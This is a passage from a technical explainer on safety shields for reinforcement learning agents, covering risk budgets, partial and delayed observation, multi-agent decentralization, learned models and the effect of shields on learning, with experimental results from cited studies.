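Some shields between these extremes keep every policy they allow within the threshold, but would lose that guarantee if they allowed any other policy. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated*. For the gates, we can choose any $p$ between 0 and 1 and let the robot drive through the east gate with probability at most $p$ and the west gate with probability at most $1-p$. The overall probability of a crash is then at most 0.5. Every $p$ gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows everything that another does, so someone has to decide which gate the robot should be freer to use.

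A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to compute one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from a log of what an agent has tried to do. Their *offline shield* starts by allowing only least-risk actions. It then goes through the log one entry at a time. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. For each entry, the builder computes the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause if the shield also allowed that choice. If that probability is within the threshold, the shield allows the choice from then on.

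Every shield built this way is safe, and as the log grows, the shields approach a saturated one. The result depends on the order of the log. If the robot's attempt to drive through the east gate comes first, the shield allows it and then rejects an attempt to drive through the west gate.

An *online shield* can start without a log. After each episode, it determines which of the agent's choices from that episode to allow in future. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it, but may allow it in the next episode.

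Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it would spare the agent from waiting. If the coin sent the robot to the east gate, the shield would let it drive through because none of the permitted risk has been used yet. The shield would let it through the west gate for the same reason. The robot would therefore crash whichever way the coin landed, even though every version of the shield was safe by itself.

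The builder can also ignore the history and record only the state and the choice. This gives a *memoryless shield*, which learns faster because permission for a choice in a state applies however the agent got there. But the safety check must then account for an agent using that permission on every visit, so the builder may have to refuse choices that would be acceptable after some histories. On the delivery route, the shield can allow either of the two shortcuts but not both.

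### How much freedom memory gave in practice

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks. Two are the corridor, a grid of 15 cells with slippery floors and a pit, and a power management problem with 797 states, in which a system serves requests before its battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. In each task, they tested a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and a random agent. Each offline shield learned from a million steps taken by the agent it would protect.

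The table gives the share of the greedy agent's choices that each shield allowed over the first 50 steps. The state-by-state shield is an additive version of the one by Jansen and colleagues. The original compares risks by their ratio, so it blocked every risky choice in these tasks, where the agent can avoid harm completely from the start.

| Task and threshold | No risk accepted | State by state | Offline, with history | Offline, memoryless |
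|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Corridor, 0.2 | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Power management, 0.2 | 77.1% | 100% (too risky) | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 20.7% | 100% (too risky) | 65.6% | 23.9% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 16.0% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 16.0% |

Without a shield, the greedy agent falls into the corridor's pit with probability 0.125, so it needs to be only slightly safer to meet a threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, the shield with history reduced the probability to 0.1 and allowed ten times as many choices as the memoryless shield, which allowed no more choices than a shield that accepts no risk. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent is safe enough without a shield, but the memoryless shield still blocked about a quarter of its choices.

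In the power management task, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more than the shield with history. Memory allows more freedom in principle, but the shield with history had to learn about each history separately and had only a million steps of data. With limited data, a shield that generalises across histories can do better. The difference was larger for the random agent, which causes harm with probability 0.131 when unshielded. At a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless shield blocked nothing, while the shield with history still blocked 16% of choices.

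The state-by-state shield exceeded the threshold in two of the five rows. In the power management task it blocked nothing, and the agent caused harm with probability 0.479. In the larger drone task it kept the probability of harm to 0.139 while allowing more than any safe shield, but its design did not guarantee this.

The online shield, which starts with no data, was usually a little stricter than the offline one. With the greedy agent at a threshold of 0.2, the online shield allowed 93.6% of choices in the corridor and 73.3% in the larger drone task, but only 53.8% in the smaller one.

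Keeping track of history had a moderate cost. With the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.2, the shields had these speeds and memory requirements across the four tasks:

| Shield | Decisions per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| No risk accepted | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 MB |
| Offline, with history | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 MB |
| Offline, memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 MB |
| Online, with history | 700–1,800 | 72–432 MB |

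The speeds were measured on a single processor core and include simulator time. The storage saved by a memoryless shield depends on the task. For power management, it needed 27 MB, compared with 391 MB for the shield with history, but in the corridor it needed slightly more than the shield with history. The online shield is slowed mainly by long episodes. In the smaller drone task, it made 2,200 decisions per second when episodes lasted 10 steps, but only 300 when they lasted 200 steps.

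### Adding a risk budget to the state

When a rule depended on history, we could make the shield memoryless again by adding an automaton's record to the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do the same for risk by adding a *risk budget* $q$ to each state $s$. In the new state $(s,q)$, $q$ is the largest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from that point. The budget starts at the threshold.

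When the agent takes an action $a$, it also has to divide its budget among the possible next states. It assigns each next state $s'$ a budget $q(s')$ such that

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q(s')\le q \quad\text{and}\quad q(s')\ge V(s').$$

Under the first condition, the average budget over the possible next states can't exceed the agent's current budget. The second condition requires each next state's budget to be at least the risk that the agent can't avoid from there. A bad state always needs a budget of 1. If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

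On the delivery route, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it has to reserve a budget of 1 for the crash, which has probability 0.1. That leaves $(0.2-0.1)/0.9$, or about 0.11, if it survives. The second shortcut needs a budget of at least 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the detour first, it reaches the second crossing with its full budget of 0.2, and the shield allows the shortcut. The two cases are now different states, so the shield can decide from the state alone.

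Under the shield, the probability of reaching a bad state within $n$ steps from any pair $(s,q)$ is at most $q$. We can prove this by induction. It is true for $n=0$, because a bad state has budget 1 and in any other state no harm has occurred yet. If it is true for $n$, then the probability of harm within $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the budgets $q(s')$, which is at most $q$. So if an agent starts with the threshold as its budget, its probability of harm stays within the threshold however it chooses among the allowed actions, even while it is still learning.

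At the gates, a robot behind this shield must declare before the coin toss how it will divide its budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the east gate and 0 to the west, which allows it to drive through the east gate only, or it can do the reverse. Both acceptable policies are possible, and no robot can drive through both gates. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it applies to shields that observe only the agent's history and current choice. Here the agent also commits in advance to what it will do on branches the shield will never observe. An existing agent that wasn't designed to handle budgets can't do this without some change.

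Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the agent loses no reward by remembering only its budget. Some memoryless policy on the pairs $(s,q)$ earns as much as the best policy for the original MDP that stays within the threshold, even one that uses the whole history. This result assumes that the shield knows $V$ exactly. In practice, the shield uses an approximation that is never too low, because an underestimate could let the agent take on more risk than its budget allows. As the approximation improves, the reward approaches the best possible if some policy is strictly safer than the threshold requires.

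The researchers tested the shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on six small tasks, including grid worlds with bombs or lava and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. They set thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, and the shielded agent stayed within its threshold throughout training in every task. It also earned significantly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two established methods for learning under constraints, which learned to respect the limit but failed to optimise the reward.

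The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. The difference was much larger in two tasks where the shortest route to the goal led past lava, so the agent had to find a longer one. The budget makes the learning problem bigger, since $q$ can be any number between 0 and 1 and the agent has to learn how to divide it. The shield also requires every probability that affects safety to be known in advance.

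Later work extends the idea. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the model, a shield with a budget can be complete even for policies that randomise and use the whole history. *ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a known model. Its budget is the expected total cost the agent may still incur, with later costs counting for less. The rules for passing this budget on hold only approximately.

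### Step limits

If a requirement covers only a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission, even an agent that simply minimises risk may need to know how many steps are left. Suppose a robot is in a damaged building where it has a 0.02 probability of an accident at every step. It can leave at any time, with a 0.05 probability of an accident on the way out, and is safe once outside. If the mission has two steps left, staying has a total risk of $1-0.98^2$, or about 0.04, so it should stay. With three steps left, staying has a risk of about 0.059, so it should leave at once.

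The right action depends on the number of steps left as well as the robot's location. If we add a countdown to the state, the agent needs no other memory. We can compute the lowest risk for zero steps left, then for one, and so on up to the limit. The table of least-risk actions has one row for each pair of location and steps left.

Jansen and colleagues avoid the countdown by always looking a fixed number of steps ahead from the agent's current state. Their Pac-Man shield looks ten steps ahead, so the same table applies throughout the game. They limited the horizon partly because harm often becomes certain over an unlimited one, and partly because errors in the learned model add up over time. But a horizon that moves with the agent can lead to bad choices. In the damaged building, a shield that always looked two steps ahead and allowed only the least risky action would keep the robot inside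 at every step, and the robot would eventually have an accident with probability 1.

A shield can also divide a risk threshold among the steps. In *RECREG* (2026), the shield allows the agent's action at step $t$ only if switching to a safe backup policy afterwards would keep the probability of harm below a limit $\epsilon_t$. If the limits add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the backup policy starts with a risk of at most $\epsilon$, the overall probability of harm is at most $\epsilon$. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

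The limits could be $\epsilon/2$, $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/8$ and so on. A shield with limits fixed in advance needs a step counter, but no record of which risks the agent has taken. It can't use the same positive limit forever, because the sum would be infinite. If it has to work for only 100 steps, it can use $\epsilon/100$ every time and needs no counter.

### Cost budgets

A budget can also limit how often an agent uses some resource. In a media streaming task used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a buffer holds up to 20 packets of data, and at each step one leaves with probability 0.7. The agent can fill the buffer at a fast rate, where a new packet arrives with probability 0.9, or at a slow rate, where the probability is 0.1. It loses a point whenever the buffer is empty, but it should use the fast rate at most 20 times in a 40-step episode.

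The number of packets in the buffer doesn't show how often the agent has used the fast rate, so the researchers added a counter to the state. This makes "use the fast rate at most 20 times" a state-based rule. The buffer can hold from 0 to 20 packets, and the counter can stop at 21, since the agent has by then broken the limit. The model therefore has $21\times22=462$ states.

If the rule allowed no exceptions, this counter would be the only memory the shield needs. But the rule in the experiment allowed a 0.001 probability of going over the limit, so the full state consisted of the number of packets, the counter and a risk budget.

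## What if the shield sees the state partly, late or through a wrong model?

All the shields so far have received the current state. Suppose instead that a robot passes an orange or a blue lamp and then enters a hall, which it must leave by the left or the right door. The left door opens onto a stairwell in the hall behind the orange lamp, and the right door does in the hall behind the blue lamp. The two halls look the same to the robot's camera, so a shield that uses only the current image has to treat them alike, and neither door is safe in both. A shield that remembers the lamp's colour can allow the safe door and block the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar environment, in which an agent has to remember an early observation until its final choice.

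### The set of possible states

A shield with incomplete sensors can keep a list of all the states the environment might be in. Let $\mathrm{obs}(s)$ be the observation that state $s$ produces. Suppose the list is $B$, the agent takes action $a$, and the next observation is $z$. The new list is then

$$B' = \{\, s' : \mathrm{obs}(s') = z \text{ and } s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

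Carr and colleagues call this set a *belief support*. In work on games, such as *Strategy Construction Parity Games*, the term is *cell*.

For example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor that ends in a staircase at cell 6. It can stop or go forward, which moves it one or two cells. Its camera shows plain floor everywhere except in cell 3, which has a painted mark.

| Moves so far | Pictures after each move | Possible cells | Is "forward" safe? |
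|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | Yes |
| Forward | Plain | 2 | Yes |
| Forward | Mark | 3 | Yes |
| Forward twice | Plain, mark | 3 | Yes |
| Forward twice | Plain, plain | 4 | No |
| Forward twice | Mark, plain | 4 or 5 | No |

The latest picture is plain in three of these rows, but "forward" is safe in only one of them.

If we treat each list as a single state, and call it bad if it contains a bad state, we get an ordinary safety game and can compute a table of allowed actions as before. The shield is memoryless on the lists, but it has to store the current list between steps, as with the valve's record. If every state produces a different observation, each list contains one state and we get the original table $T$ back.

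John Reif introduced this construction for games in 1984, and *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) extends it from safety to other goals that the player can judge from the observations. Winning strategies in the two games correspond, so the table still allows every action that a winning strategy could take.

The shield can't simply allow whatever is safe in every state on the list. In the halls, each state is winning on its own because it has one safe door, but the list of both halls is losing. A shield for a robot that can't see the lamps would have to keep it out of the halls.

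As before, probabilities don't matter if the rule allows no risk, so the shield only needs to know which transitions are possible.

### How much memory this can take

An environment with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ non-empty sets of states, or about a million when $n = 20$. Many of these sets may never occur. If the agent can win without knowing which state of a set it is in, it can also win from any smaller set inside it, so it is enough to store the winning sets that are not contained in a larger winning set. The 2007 algorithm uses this fact to avoid building the whole game.

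But no method can avoid exponential memory in every case. Berwanger and Doyen (2008), in *On the Power of Imperfect Information*, prove this with counters made of loops whose lengths are prime numbers. In a simplified version, Adam secretly places a token on one of three loops, which have 2, 3 and 5 places. The token moves one place per round. Eve sees nothing, and in each round she must press one of four buttons:

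- Buttons 2, 3 and 5 each set off an alarm if the token is on the loop of that length and is just completing it.
- The reset button sets off an alarm unless the token is just completing its loop.

In round $t$, the token completes a loop of length $q$ if $q$ divides $t$. Since Eve doesn't know which loop the token is on, she needs a button that is safe for all three. If $t$ is not a multiple of 30, at least one of 2, 3 and 5 does not divide $t$. The button with that number is safe and the reset button isn't. If $t$ is a multiple of 30, only the reset button is safe. So Eve has to press the reset button in rounds 30, 60, 90 and so on, and in no others.

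Because she sees nothing, her strategy with $m$ memory states must eventually repeat in a cycle of at most $m$ rounds. She therefore needs at least 30 memory states, although the loops have only 10 places in total. Loops for the first ten primes have 129 places in total, and she needs almost 6.5 billion memory states.

Berwanger and Doyen also prove that deciding who wins a safety game with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete. Any algorithm for this problem must take exponential time on some games, whereas linear time is enough when the players see everything. The same counters let them turn any parity game with imperfect information into a safety game of polynomial size, so safety is no longer an easier goal than parity under partial observation.

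### Experiments with partial observation

The worst case does not always occur in practice. Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks and computed each shield within a few minutes. In *Obstacle*, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It can observe only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In *Evade*, which has 4,232 states, an agent that sees only a short distance flees from a faster robot. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving.

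The main experiments used the REINFORCE learning algorithm and 5,000 training episodes, each of which could contain at most one violation. A shielded agent never broke the safety rule in any of the six tasks, while an unshielded agent broke it on average 3,153 times per task during training and 1,023 times afterwards.

The researchers also gave unshielded agents the list of possible states as an extra input. This often helped them learn faster, but they still took unsafe actions. The list summarises the past, but an unshielded agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous in those states by trying them.

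In one run of *Evade*, the pursuer could have been in so many places that the shield blocked two of the agent's moves. The agent then scanned the grid, which ruled out some of those places. But the shield did little to improve the agent's performance in this task, because it often had nothing to block and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely even without it.

Later work has tried to keep the lists small and to allow for unreliable sensors. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield from smaller ones, each of which tracks sets of limited size. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) handles agents whose perception sometimes misclassifies what they see. If any picture could come from almost any state, a list of possible states rules out very little, so this shield tracks a range of probabilities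 for the states instead. It guarantees safety only with high probability and for a limited number of steps.

### Late observations

A late observation also leaves several possible current states. If the newest observation is $\delta$ steps old but shows the whole state at that time, the shield can discard everything before it but has to store the $\delta$ actions the agent has taken since.

Suppose the observations in the example of the driver near the cliff arrive one step late. The latest one puts the car at distance 12 and speed 2, but the driver has since chosen another speed, and the car may have slid on ice.

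| Speed chosen since | Possible distance now | Next speeds the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 or 10 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 10 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 9 or 8 | 2 |

The observation is the same in all three rows, but the allowed speeds differ. In the middle row, the car may be at distance 10, where the original table also allows speed 3. The shield blocks that speed because the car may instead be at distance 9.

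For the car, delay only reduces the choice of safe actions, because braking is safe in every winning state. In other games, delay can make winning impossible. Cano Córdoba gives an example with a delay of one step in which only action *a* is safe if the agent last took *a*, and only *b* is safe if it last took *b*. An agent that has forgotten its last action has no action that is safe in both cases.

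*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes shields for delays up to a fixed maximum. The shield's table has an entry for each combination of an observed state and a queue of $\delta$ actions, where $\delta$ is the delay. With $k$ available actions, each state has $k^\delta$ possible queues, so the table grows exponentially with the delay.

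To limit this growth, they use an earlier algorithm by Chen and others that starts with the ordinary table for no delay and increases the delay one step at a time. To get from a delay of $d-1$ to $d$, it considers every state the environment could have reached one step after the observed one, and allows only the actions that the previous table allows in all of them. Some combinations then have no allowed action left, so the algorithm removes them and repeats the check. If the agent can't win from a state with a short delay, it can't win from there with a longer one either, so the algorithm deletes such states before increasing the delay again.

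The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driver program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield controlled only one of them. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres up to 100, and its speed in whole metres per second up to 20, which gives about 1.15 million states. Every half second, each car could accelerate, brake or coast. With a delay of three steps there are 27 possible queues, so a full table would have about 31 million entries.

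In the other scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move 1 metre in any direction every half second. The car was not allowed to drive faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead of it. Computing the shields took the following times:

| Delay | Two cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 second | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 167 seconds | 119 seconds |

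Each extra step multiplied the time by 3.5 to 4, which is close to the number of actions. The shields prevented collisions in every test. With longer delays, they braked earlier and switched on and off more often, because they guarded against dangerous moves that the other car didn't make.

A simpler experiment measured what delay costs the agent. A robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

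| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

When the shield in this experiment had to replace an action, it picked the safe action with the best average distance from danger across all the states the robot and child might be in. The researchers also tried a measure designed for delay, the longest delay under which the agent could still win from a state. It usually led to the same replacement but took more computation.

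### Several agents without a common controller

When several agents share an environment, a central shield can check their combined action. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and either may go through while the other waits, but they must not go through together. If they can't communicate, each needs its own shield, and neither shield can see what the other robot is about to do.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into individual ones. Every combination of actions that the individual shields allow must be safe, and each shield must be able to update its own memory without observing the other agents' actions. A memoryless central shield always meets the second requirement because it has no memory to update. Meeting the first requirement still takes a fixed right of way at the doorway. For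 example, one robot may go or wait while the other must wait.

The algorithm starts with a single safe combination of actions for each situation. It then tries adding actions for one agent at a time, and keeps an action only if all the new combinations satisfy both requirements. The order of these attempts affects which agent gets the right of way.

This took away surprisingly little of the agents' freedom in their experiments. Two agents, each with five possible actions, moved around a grid, giving 25 combinations. The central shield allowed 23.3 of them on average, and the individual shields allowed 22.1. Agents with either kind of shield never collided, while unshielded agents collided in some of the mazes even after training.

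In another task, the agents had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. The individual shields inferred the momentum from changes in these positions, while the agents used only the latest observation. Without shields, the agents broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes from random starting positions, compared with about 3 times when they could also observe their relative velocity. With shields, they never broke it.

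Momentum is an easy case because both agents can infer the same state. In general, they may consider different states possible. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) gives an example in which agent 1 considers states A and C possible. If the state is A, agent 2 considers A and B possible, and if it is C, agent 2 considers C and D possible. Agent 1 can rule out B and D but still has to take them into account, because agent 2 can't rule them out and its choice depends on what agent 1 would do there. This reasoning can continue through more and more states.

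Melcer and his co-authors avoid it by solving for all agents at once. They write one logical formula requiring that every agent have an allowed action after every observation and that no unsafe combination occur. A SAT solver then searches for lists of allowed actions that satisfy the formula. If it finds none, or the lists are too restrictive, the shields can also use the last few observations, though each added observation can greatly increase the computing time. No algorithm can solve the problem in every case, because it is closely related to one that is undecidable. With a single agent, an algorithm can solve every case, though it may be slow.

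### What the model leaves out

A shield can make up for poor sensors by storing more history, but not for a model that omits something the environment can do. Suppose the robot in the corridor can sometimes slide three cells instead of two, and the shield's model leaves this out. The robot starts in cell 1, goes forward, and the camera shows plain floor. According to its model, the robot must be in cell 2, so the shield allows "forward" again. But the robot may be in cell 4, where another move forward can take it down the stairs. A longer record wouldn't help, because the shield would interpret it using the same model.

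Sometimes the record does reveal a mistake in the model. If the robot is on the mark and tries to go forward, but its wheels spin, it sees the mark again. No cell fits that observation, so the list of possible cells is empty. The empty list shows that the model is wrong, but not which actions are safe.

Including transitions that never happen is much less harmful. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states remains safe if its model contains every real transition, even if it also contains false ones. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, they require the model to have exactly the right transitions, because the only path to the goal in the model might otherwise depend on a false one. Neither result requires the model's probabilities to be correct.

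Designers can therefore make the model pessimistic, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues did by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. Their simulated car still occasionally entered states in which the shield had no allowed action, because the grid only approximated the car's motion. No violation followed, but the proof didn't cover those moments. Melcer and colleagues report finding subtle but serious bugs in several versions of their models before getting the models right, even though their environments were only small grids.

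### Shields learned from experience

If no model is available, the shield may have to learn one while the agent learns its task. Waga, Castellano and colleagues do this in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), using a version of RPNI, an algorithm that infers a finite-state machine from examples.

The algorithm starts by giving every recorded history its own state, so the machine initially keeps every history separate. It then merges the states of histories that seem to have the same future. With the water tank, it might merge "open for three seconds" with "open for four seconds", because the same actions have been acceptable after both. The merging can show how much of the past matters without anyone having to write a rule. The shield uses the resulting machine as its model, and the researchers regularly rebuild both as new histories arrive.

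The original RPNI merges two histories unless the log contains evidence against merging them. Early in training, this can make the shield much too strict. If the log shows only that closing the valve after one second is a violation, the algorithm may treat three seconds like one and block closing altogether. Waga and colleagues therefore merge histories only if long enough recorded sequences support the merge. They also allow any action whose result the machine can't predict, since otherwise the agent could never explore.

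Because of this optimism, the shield no longer guarantees safety. It can block an action the agent has never tried in the present situation, if the machine has merged that situation with one where the action caused harm. But it can't prevent the first accident of a new kind, and a wrong merge may make a dangerous action look safe. In experiments, the shield significantly reduced the number of violations during training but did not eliminate them.

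Tappler (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, points out that this method assumes a deterministic environment, and instead learns an MDP, in which the same action can have several outcomes. A shield of the kind Jansen and colleagues designed then uses the MDP to compare the risks of the available actions. Melcer's more recent work, which covers several agents and uses no model, also aims only to reduce violations.

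Some shields from 2026 recover part of the guarantee by making more assumptions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes the states and possible transitions are known and estimates only the transition probabilities, updating the shield as the agent learns. It needs these probabilities because its rule allows some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* learns a statistical model of continuous motion and limits the probability of harm rather than ruling harm out.

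Estimated probabilities can be dangerously wrong when there is little data. Suppose a robot has crossed a wet tile 50 times without falling. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but if the true probability of a fall is 0.05, there is still about an 8% chance of 50 safe crossings in a row. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows in experiments that shields based on such single estimates can violate their safety requirement.

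Its own shield uses a range of probabilities that fit the data and must be safe for all of them. For the wet tile, a 95% confidence range would extend up to about 0.058, so the shield would treat each crossing as that risky. If the range contains the true probabilities, the shield is safe throughout training. As the robot collects more data, the range narrows and the shield blocks fewer actions.

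## What happens when an agent learns behind a shield?

A shield limits which actions an agent can try, so it affects what the agent can learn. A memoryless shield leaves an ordinary MDP in which some states offer fewer actions, and the usual learning algorithms still work. A shield with memory can make the environment look inconsistent to an agent that sees only the environment's state, so the agent needs to see the shield's memory too.

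### Learning with a memoryless shield

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards $r$ plus the discounted value of the best next action. Behind a shield that offers the actions in the table $T$, this target becomes

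$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in T(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Only the maximum changes, and it now covers the allowed actions instead of all of them. The states, probabilities and rewards are the same, so this is still Q-learning on an MDP. The estimates converge under the usual conditions, which require the agent to keep trying every allowed action in every state and to make gradually smaller corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the same reasoning covers every algorithm that converges on MDPs. It doesn't apply to algorithms without a convergence guarantee, as those that use large neural networks often are.

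The agent converges to the best policy that obeys the table. Because the table allows every action that a winning strategy could take, this is also the best safe policy. Policies that use the history can't do better, since a finite MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal memoryless policy.

The argument also works for a shield that replaces actions. If the shield always substitutes speed 2 when the driver near the cliff asks for speed 3, then "speed 3" is another action with the same effects as "speed 2". The argument still works if the shield chooses its substitute at random, as long as the probabilities never change.

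*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore makes fixed restrictions and corrections a condition for convergence. A shield doesn't meet this condition if, during training, it updates its model or an operator adjusts its risk limit. The standard results then apply only once the shield stops changing.

### When the agent can't see the shield's memory

The water tank's shield has to track how long the valve has held its setting. Suppose the agent sees only the water level and whether the valve is open, and the shield keeps the valve open whenever the agent tries to close it too soon. Then "close" sometimes works and sometimes does nothing, even when the agent sees the same water level and valve setting.

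Randomness alone would not be a problem, since actions in an MDP can have random outcomes. But here the probabilities depend on the agent's own habits. Suppose the agent asks to close an open valve with probability $p$ at every step, and the water level never interferes. The shield refuses any request in the first two steps and grants the first one after that. Each opening therefore leads to an average of $2p$ refused requests and one granted request, so the share that succeeds is

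$$\frac{1}{1+2p}.$$

An agent that asks at every step succeeds a third of the time, while one that asks with probability 0.1 succeeds about 83% of the time. As the agent learns, it changes how often it asks, which changes the action's apparent effect, so there is no fixed transition function for it to learn.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent sees both the shield's memory state and the environment's state. "Close" then always fails when the valve has been open for one or two steps and always works after three or more. The agent learns on the product, which is an MDP, so the convergence results apply again.

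A shield that lists the allowed actions reveals part of its memory through the list. If "close" is missing, the agent can infer that it has to wait, but not whether it has to wait one more second or two more.

The shield keeps its own record of the history, so the agent is just as safe whether or not it can see that record. An agent that can't see it may learn badly, but one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy doesn't need to see it.

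Showing the agent more information also gives it more situations to learn about. With six possible valve records, the tank has six times as many situations as water levels. A risk budget makes the learning problem bigger too, and in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* the agent's state includes both an automaton's record and a budget.

### What reward should a replaced action get?

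If the shield replaces speed 3 with speed 2, the reward that follows is the result of speed 2. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting it to speed 2, because otherwise the agent may associate rewards with actions that never happened. This doesn't settle what the agent should learn about speed 3. If it learns nothing, its estimate for speed 3 stays at its initial value, and if that value is high, the agent may keep choosing speed 3 indefinitely.

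Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for the rejected action. The agent can penalize it and learn that speed 3 is a bad choice without going over the cliff. Or the agent can give it the same reward as the action that replaced it. It then learns that choosing speed 3 works as well as choosing speed 2, which is true as long as the shield is there.

The shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent is penalized for unsafe requests. If these requests earn the same reward as safe ones, the policy that the agent considers optimal can include them. Penalties make them less attractive but don't guarantee that the final policy contains none. An agent that chooses from a list of safe actions also needs the shield, because it has never tried the blocked actions and has no reason to avoid them if they become available.

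Ranking several actions lets the agent learn more from each step. If it submits three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for all three and for the action the shield chose instead.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest replacing an unsafe action with the safe one that has the highest estimated value. The replacement changes as the estimates change, but the method is equivalent to the agent submitting a complete ranking of actions to a shield with a fixed rule. They warn that replacing actions can bias what the agent learns, a problem that a list of allowed actions avoids.

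### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues presented their experiments at a conference in 2018. They tested shields in four kinds of environment:

| Task | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | Q-learning | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds | Faster |
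| Car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | 2 seconds | Faster |
| *Seaquest* | Deep Q-network | Not reported | No change |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Under 1 second | Faster |

Shielded agents never broke the safety rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but took much longer without one.

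On the smaller grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in order. The bomb rule allows at most two steps in a row on a bomb. The counter for this rule adds very little to the learning problem, because the count matters only on the four bomb tiles. Each bomb tile has two safe counts, one and two, so there are only four more combinations of position and count than there are positions.

On this grid, a shielded robot and an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties both reached the highest reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never did. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected found the best route. Agents that submitted one action at a time, or received penalties, learned a worse route.

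In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. The shield enforced the oxygen rule and a second rule that stopped the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent's score was about the same as without a shield.

### More recent experiments

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025 in *Communications of the ACM*, includes a newer test of whether a shield speeds up learning. A drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone, and the shield was designed as if the second drone were trying to hit the first. On average over five runs, the shielded drone converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and it never collided with anything. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward.

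The shield helped so much because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the agent no longer had to learn it. But a shield can also slow learning. The review notes that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a strict shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. In a version of the task with wind, a shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a long detour and earn a lower reward than it did with shields that allowed a little risk.

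Pranger and Könighofer also averaged over five runs. In one of their grid worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The agent soon learned to reach the goal with a shield that accepted no risk, but without a shield it never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. In another grid world, slippery tiles ran beside a pool of lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward even though it kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward did not show whether it had become safe.

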